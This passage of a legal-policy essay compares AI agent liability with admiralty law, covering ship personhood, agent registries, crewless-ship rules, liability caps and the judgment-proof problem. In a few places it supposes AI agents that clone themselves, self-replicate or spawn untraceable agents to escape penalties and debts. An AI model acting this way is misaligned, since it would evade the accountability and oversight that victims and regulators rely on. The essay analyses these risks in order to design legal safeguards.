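However, Anderson's sea corporation had human owners, who appointed its managers. On his reading, the ship is a precedent for building a company around an agent, but it gives little support for granting legal status to an agent that nobody owns. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes roughly this kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and humans would own.

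A third reading looks outside law and economics. In *Normative Transplants*, a book chapter due out in 2026, Leshem argues that nineteenth-century American judges took the personality of ships from literature and culture, where people had long spoken of ships as persons. Influential twentieth-century judges traced it to religion instead; Learned Hand, for example, called it a relic of animism. Marshall's remark about an offence "committed by the vessel" fits Leshem's account at least as well as it fits Holmes's. Leshem's abstract, posted by Ernst (2026) under the title *Leshem on Ships as Legal Persons*, draws conclusions for possible future legal persons, including AI systems. One is that a legal person created for practical reasons may also have roots outside the law. Another is that calling its status "fictional" is partly a value judgment.

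If Leshem is right, usefulness may not decide AI's legal status. Many people already talk to chatbots as if to a person, and judges could pick up the habit as their predecessors picked up "she" for a ship. But no company designed the custom of calling ships "she" to sell more ships. Leibo and colleagues warn that developers choose how human an AI seems and have commercial reasons to make it seem more human. They also expect users attached to their AI companions to press for legal protections. An AI company could thus influence its own product's legal status by how it designs the product's personality.

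### Keeping a human responsible

Many lawyers would rather ensure that an identifiable person or company always answers for an AI agent. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concedes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but argues that they should not do so now because it would obscure who is accountable. Companies have already tried to use the idea as a defense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), in which the airline argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The airline was easy to find and able to pay, but it would have had a stronger defense if the chatbot had been a legal person.

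Under admiralty law, a ship's owner can remain liable even when the ship is liable too. The port of New Orleans sued the tanker, its owner and its manager together, and the tanker's liability didn't release the other two. An AI liability law that copied this would add the AI agent as a defendant and leave the company's own liability unchanged.

Shruti Rajagopalan makes a more general objection in an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through people whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Corporations, Hindu idols and waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) all work this way. Some AI agents have no such person behind them. Making such an agent a legal person would put its name on the lawsuit but give the court only "a caption without a representative,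 assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

Rajagopalan also borrows from the law of ships, but from the part that regulates them. She would combine rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and trucks into a system under which agents are registered and identifiable, somebody has the money to cover the harm they do, and the authorities can suspend them. Ships are already registered, but they can also be arrested to secure payment. When the Atlantic Asphalt hit the American Heritage, the port could name the tanker's owner and manager within hours. It still wanted the tanker seized, because knowing a Liberian company's name does not ensure that it will pay.

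Other proposals also begin with a register. Blycha and colleagues would register each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified persons, with a way to revoke the agent's authority to act. *Agents, Inc*, by Werbach, models registration on company law. It would offer limited liability as an incentive to register and let courts set the limit aside as a safeguard.

Leibo and colleagues considered requiring a human sponsor for an AI agent and found this insufficient. The sponsor might be an owner, who has rights over the agent, or a guardian, who has a duty to look after it. Either could try to escape liability by arguing that they did not control the agent's decision and could not have foreseen it. Either could also die, disappear or hide behind anonymous companies, leaving the victim with no sponsor to sue.

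A legislature can address the argument about control by making sponsors strictly liable, so that they pay even if they were not careless. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that the law could apply this standard to a company whose AI sets up a business without its knowledge. A missing sponsor is a more serious problem, because a duty to register does not help someone injured by an unregistered agent. Rajagopalan herself finds that agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail when there is no identifiable developer or deployer. Agents without an identifiable sponsor may also become easier to create. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic's October 2026 research, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*.

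It is unclear how often this will happen. Leibo and colleagues expect agents without a findable owner to become common, but they support this prediction with hypothetical cases. In the recent disputes that Blycha and colleagues describe, there was somebody to sue. On 16 November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents.

Fagan would assign a new owner even to an agent that nobody can trace to an existing one, rather than make the agent a legal person. A firm would own an agent running on its private servers. An agent running in a public cloud would belong to whoever first gained access to its decrypted code and took control, and that owner would take on its taxes and liabilities along with its earnings. The government could pay bounties for agents that nobody would otherwise want. Fagan doubts that legal personhood would help, because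 an agent could avoid its debts by creating more untraceable agents, having them do the work and secretly collecting the money from them.

Fagan's solution resembles admiralty practice in that a ship sold by a court also gets a new owner. But the two treat old debts differently. Under Fagan's rule, people would hesitate to claim an agent that had just caused an expensive accident. A court could instead sell an ownerless agent free of old claims, as it would an arrested ship, and pay the victims from the proceeds, if it could find the agent and a buyer.

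The agent whose owner has died is easier to deal with than Leibo and colleagues suggest. When an owner dies, property usually passes to the heirs or, if there are none, to the state, so the agent would usually still have an owner. But the heirs may not know that the agent exists and may have done nothing wrong, so a victim who sued them for negligence would probably lose. The victim would then be in roughly the same position as the owners of the Kentucky if they could not have sued the China itself. A legislature could similarly help the agent's victim by making the agent's money liable. It would not need to call the agent a person unless it also wanted the agent to own the money.

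## Assets, arrest and incentives: crewless ships compared with software agents

### The crewless ship

A ship without a crew still has a hull that a marshal can seize, an entry in a national register and usually an insurer. Someone it injured could sue it in rem, much as the port of New Orleans sued the Atlantic Asphalt. A few such ships already exist. Carey (2023) notes in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* that the Mayflower, a software-steered research vessel, crossed the Atlantic in June 2022 with nobody aboard.

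In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) for ships that can operate to some degree without human involvement. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments may choose whether to apply it. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). A binding version should follow in 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

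Under the Code, each of these ships should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations center, but should be on the ship if anyone else is. Command can pass between masters during a voyage, but only one may hold it at a time. Chief Justice Marshall reasoned that a ship acts through her master, and under the Code she still has one. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, questions whether anything on a ship can be completely autonomous under rules that demand so much human oversight. The oversight helps an accident victim, however, because there is a person who may have been careless.

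The Code does not settle civil liability for accidents or decide who answers for what software does, as da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. Da Luz also warns of a "capability gap", in which a master is formally responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time or controls to command it. A master who gets ten seconds' warning of a collision has probably not been negligent, so identifying the master may not help the victim much. The IMO's Legal Committee decided in April 2026 that it was too early to set up a working group on these ships, according to a meeting summary by LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's ship register.

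### When software navigates

A collision victim normally has to prove fault, and Carey argues that this will be hard when software chooses the course. The shipowner may have bought the navigation system from one company and hired another to monitor the ship from shore. A system that learns from experience may also do something its designers never intended. Carey cites the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer, who argues that the law should therefore impose strict liability. Soyer adds that dividing blame among several firms would be slow and expensive, and that the public might accept crewless ships more readily if compensation were certain.

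Strict liability can give potential victims a bad incentive, as lawmakers noticed early. Under the Rôles d'Oléron, a collection of sea laws from about 1150, a moving ship that struck an anchored one was liable for only half the total damage if its crew swore that the collision was not deliberate. The stated reason was that owners might otherwise put a decayed old ship in the way of a better one. A modern rule could address this by reducing compensation for victims who were themselves at fault.

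Fault may be easier to prove than it seems. A court can compare a ship's movements with the international collision regulations, which set out when ships must give way and require a proper lookout and a safe speed, without understanding the ship's software. Under the MASS Code, ships should also keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. It will often be clear that the ship maneuvered badly, but less clear whether its owner was to blame.

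Sir Nigel Teare, a former English admiralty judge, considered the shipowner's position in a 2023 speech about cargo claims. Under the Hague Rules, an international convention on carrying goods by sea, a shipowner must take proper care to make the ship seaworthy before it sails, but is not liable to cargo owners for the crew's careless navigation. The two can be hard to tell apart. *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?* (The Maritime Executive, 2023) recounts the case of the CMA CGM Libra, a container ship that ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen in 2011. The UK Supreme Court held the owner responsible because the crew's plan for the voyage was defective before departure, which made the ship unseaworthy.

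Teare made a similar distinction for software. If a software defect caused the error, the ship would presumably be unseaworthy, but the owner would be liable only if it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. The owner's duty would begin when it took possession of the software, so it would not be liable for a programmer's earlier carelessness. Teare suspected that careless monitoring by the owner would be hard to prove. If the artificial intelligence made a bad decision at sea, he thought a court might well call it "negligent navigation by the computer", according to Offshore Energy's *AAA Chair*.

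Calling the computer's mistake negligent navigation would hurt cargo owners, because the Hague Rules excuse the shipowner for that kind of negligence. It would help the owners of another ship damaged in a collision, who need to prove negligent navigation. The label also fits the personification theory better than it fits ordinary employment law. A computer is not an employee, so employment law would have to be extended to hold the owner liable for its mistakes. A court that regards the ship itself as the wrongdoer only has to decide whether the ship was at fault.

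### Who gets the cap

The owner of a crewless ship can cap its liability like any other shipowner, but the companies that help run the ship may not be able to. The LLMC, the convention that caps liability by tonnage, protects a ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator, and anyone for whose conduct they are responsible. In The Stema Barge II, a case about an unmanned barge, the trial judge, Teare, held that a company could be an "operator" if its staff boarded the vessel and ran it with the owner's permission. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2021, holding that an operator must have some management and control of the vessel.

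Carey's *Pushing the limits* (2024) concludes that a remote operations center might not qualify for the liability cap, and that software suppliers do not. A center that employs the master has a better argument for qualifying than Carey allows, because a shipowner is normally responsible for the master's conduct. If a center or supplier has no cap, victims will have good reason to sue it instead of the owner.

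Carey would extend the cap to remote operators, because one with unlimited liability might go bankrupt and leave victims with nothing. A single software fault could affect many ships at once, and Carey estimates that ten accidents like the Dali's could cost more than $40 billion. How many caps would apply is also unclear, because the convention sets one for each "distinct occasion", and a faulty update that runs two ships aground could count as one occasion or two. Carey thinks two is more logical under the present text, because the convention ties each cap to a ship.

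A 2021 IMO resolution calls the convention's cap "virtually unbreakable" and treats the conduct of the master and crew as irrelevant. Carey argues that artificial intelligence makes the cap even harder to break, since nobody can prove that software meant to cause a loss. But the test is what the owner personally intended or knew. If managers sent a ship out after engineers had warned them that its navigation system would probably cause a collision, the owner could still lose the cap's protection.

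### What a court could sell

An arrested ship is often worth millions of dollars, but an AI agent may do great damage and have almost nothing a court could sell. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent as its interaction history, some data, tools and connecting code, combined with a base language model. The valuable part is usually the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and these often belong to another company that charges for access.

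Under ordinary law, a court could not sell a model developer's weights to pay a customer's debts. Admiralty law is harsher on owners. In Holmes's example, the owner of the Ticonderoga could lose the ship because of the fault of a captain chosen by the lessee. If lawmakers copied that rule exactly, someone harmed by a customer's agent could seize the developer's weights. Developers would then charge customers for the risk or make them buy insurance, as shipowners can when they lease out ships. But a claim over one customer's agent could interrupt a service that millions of other people use, and a forced sale could transfer a powerful model to a dangerous buyer.

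Other weights would fetch little at a court sale because anyone can download the model for free. A competitor might want an operator's customized model or private data, but would pay less if the operator could have kept a copy. Computing credit, a prepaid right to use a provider's servers or models, is often worth little at auction because providers commonly forbid customers to transfer it.

Money is the most useful asset to seize because it does not have to be sold. The money in a bank account normally belongs to a person or company that the victim could also sue in personam, but a cryptocurrency wallet need not have a named holder. To take what is in the wallet, a court must get the private key or find an exchange or issuer that can freeze the funds. An agent could empty a bank account or a wallet much faster than a ship could leave the court's jurisdiction.

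A lien on the agent's account could still help the victim by ranking the claim ahead of the operator's other debts. But it would be harder to enforce than a maritime lien, because money mixes with other money as it moves, while a ship remains recognizable after a sale.

### Arresting something that can be copied

While a marshal holds a ship in New Orleans, its owner cannot earn freight with it, and so has a strong reason to post security for its release. A program, however, may be running on servers in several countries. If a court seizes one copy, the operator can start another from a backup, perhaps within minutes, and has little reason to pay for the first one's release.

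A court could still order a hosting company to preserve the agent's records as evidence or to shut the agent down, which might stop further harm. Neither order would compensate the victim. To put real pressure on the operator, the court has to take something the operator cannot copy, such as a payment account, a web address or a license.

Leibo and colleagues recognize this problem. They compare an agent that clones itself to escape a penalty to a "phoenix company", a business that closes and reopens under another name to avoid its debts. They would create a scarce asset by law. Agents would need a registration certificate to do business, and a court could seize the registered title. Model suppliers would check an agent's credentials before serving it, and other agents would risk penalties for dealing with one that had lost its registration. Permanent records would link new agents to their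 creators, so a regulator could place a penalized operator's later agents on probation.

Revoking a certificate would punish an operator whose business depended on it, but might raise no money for the victim. A court can sell a certificate only if another operator is allowed to use it. Leibo and colleagues suggest making agents' identities non-transferable so that nobody can escape a bad reputation by acquiring a new identity. A certificate tied to such an identity would have no resale value. The plan also depends heavily on the model suppliers, which Leibo and colleagues expect to be few and identifiable, but an agent running on downloaded weights would not need a supplier's permission.

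Registers also fail in shipping. According to LISCR, the IMO's Legal Committee noted in April 2026 that more than 500 ships were sailing under false flags, some with counterfeit certificates or manipulated tracking signals. Port officials can at least board a ship with forged papers, but an unregistered software agent may be much harder to find.

Registered capital or insurance would do more for victims. Leibo and colleagues take the idea from the Roman peculium, a fund that a slave owner let a slave use for business. The owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. Their "digital peculium" would require an escrow account or insurance policy to cover harm by an agent. It would serve the same purpose as the bond that replaces an arrested ship, but it would exist before the accident, and a court could use it wherever the program was running. Lawmakers would have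 to decide whether a thousand copies of an agent need one fund or a thousand, since a shared flaw could make them all fail together. If the fund also capped the operator's liability, as the peculium did for the slave owner, it would weaken the operator's reason to prevent large harms.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call that weaker incentive moral hazard: people take less care when others will bear part of the loss. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed the version that arises when an injurer cannot pay in full in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an operator has assets A at stake and spends x on care. An accident would do harm H, and its probability p(x) falls as the operator spends more. An operator who must pay for the harm it causes, but can lose no more than A, chooses x to minimize

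x + p(x) × min(A, H).

Here min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H. Society also bears any harm the operator cannot pay for, so the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × H. When A is smaller than H, each dollar spent on care saves the operator less than it saves society, so the operator tends to spend too little.

Imagine a precaution that costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 3% to 1%.

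| Who bears the loss | Amount at stake | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 million | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Operator with $50 million at stake | $50 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Operator with $5 million at stake | $5 million | $0.15 million | $0.05 million | $0.1 million |

The precaution's benefit to society is twice its cost. But an operator with $5 million at stake would spend $1 million to save itself $0.1 million, so it declines. It would need more than $50 million at stake to gain from the precaution. The same operator may also run agents that nobody should run. If an agent earns a profit of $1 million and creates an expected harm of $3 million, the operator still gains, because it expects to pay for only $0.15 million of that harm.

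A shipowner in the same position often has more to lose, because an accident can destroy the ship as well as hurt other people. If the owner's liability stopped at $5 million but the accident would also sink its uninsured $60 million ship, the precaution would save the owner an expected $1.3 million, so the owner would take it. Insurance on the ship weakens this motive. An operator whose AI agent causes a disaster may lose only a program it can copy again, so an equally low liability cap would be more dangerous for AI agents than for ships.

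Compulsory insurance is the most obvious remedy. If an insurer covers the full $100 million and can check whether the operator has taken the precaution, it can charge a careful operator about $2 million less. The operator then gains $1 million by taking the precaution. If the insurer cannot check, it must charge careful and careless operators the same, and the operator no longer saves even $0.1 million by being careful. Victims would receive compensation, but accidents would be at least as frequent. Too little cover also weakens the incentive, since a $20 million policy would reduce a careful operator's premium by only about $0.4 million, less than the precaution costs.

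Insurers can inspect ships and compare them with long records of past losses. The MASS Code's certificates and logs should help them do the same for crewless ships. A software agent's behavior can change with an update, which makes earlier inspections less useful. A flaw shared by many agents could also produce many claims at once, but insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming in the same year.

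Victims cannot always collect the full amount of a valid insurance policy. In July 2020 the bulk carrier Wakashio ran aground off Mauritius and spilled about 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil. According to Carey, the ship had compulsory cover of 46.5 million special drawing rights, but Mauritius had joined only the 1976 version of the LLMC, with a cap of 13 million. The owners asked a court there to limit the claims to the equivalent of $16.6 million. In April 2026 the IMO's Legal Committee discussed another case, in which a ship sank and claimants could not effectively enforce its insurance.

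Lawmakers could instead remove the cap when the operator's own managers were at fault, as the 1851 Act does for shipowners. Suppose an operator has $200 million, but the law normally caps its liability at $5 million. If skipping the precaution meant losing the cap, the operator's expected liability would be $3 million. Taking the precaution would cost $1.05 million, including the remaining risk, so the operator would take it. The rule has no such effect on a company with only $5 million in assets. Shipping groups often put each ship in a separate company, and an AI business could do the same with its agents.

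Paying injured people before lenders, a feature of admiralty law that Anderson admires, would divide the available money better. Suppose a lender with a mortgage-like claim provided $4 million of the operator's $5 million. Under ordinary insolvency rules, the lender would usually take its $4 million first, leaving $1 million for the victims. If the victims were paid first, they would get all $5 million. But the lender and operator together would still have only $5 million at stake, so the $1 million precaution would save them just $0.1 million.

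When an operator has too little to lose, a regulator may have to require precautions directly. The MASS Code takes this approach and calls for safety tests, risk assessments and surveys before a ship is certified. This can keep an operator without money out of business before it hurts anyone, but only if the regulator knows which precautions are worth their cost. The IMO plans to gather several years of experience with crewless ships before it makes its rules binding.
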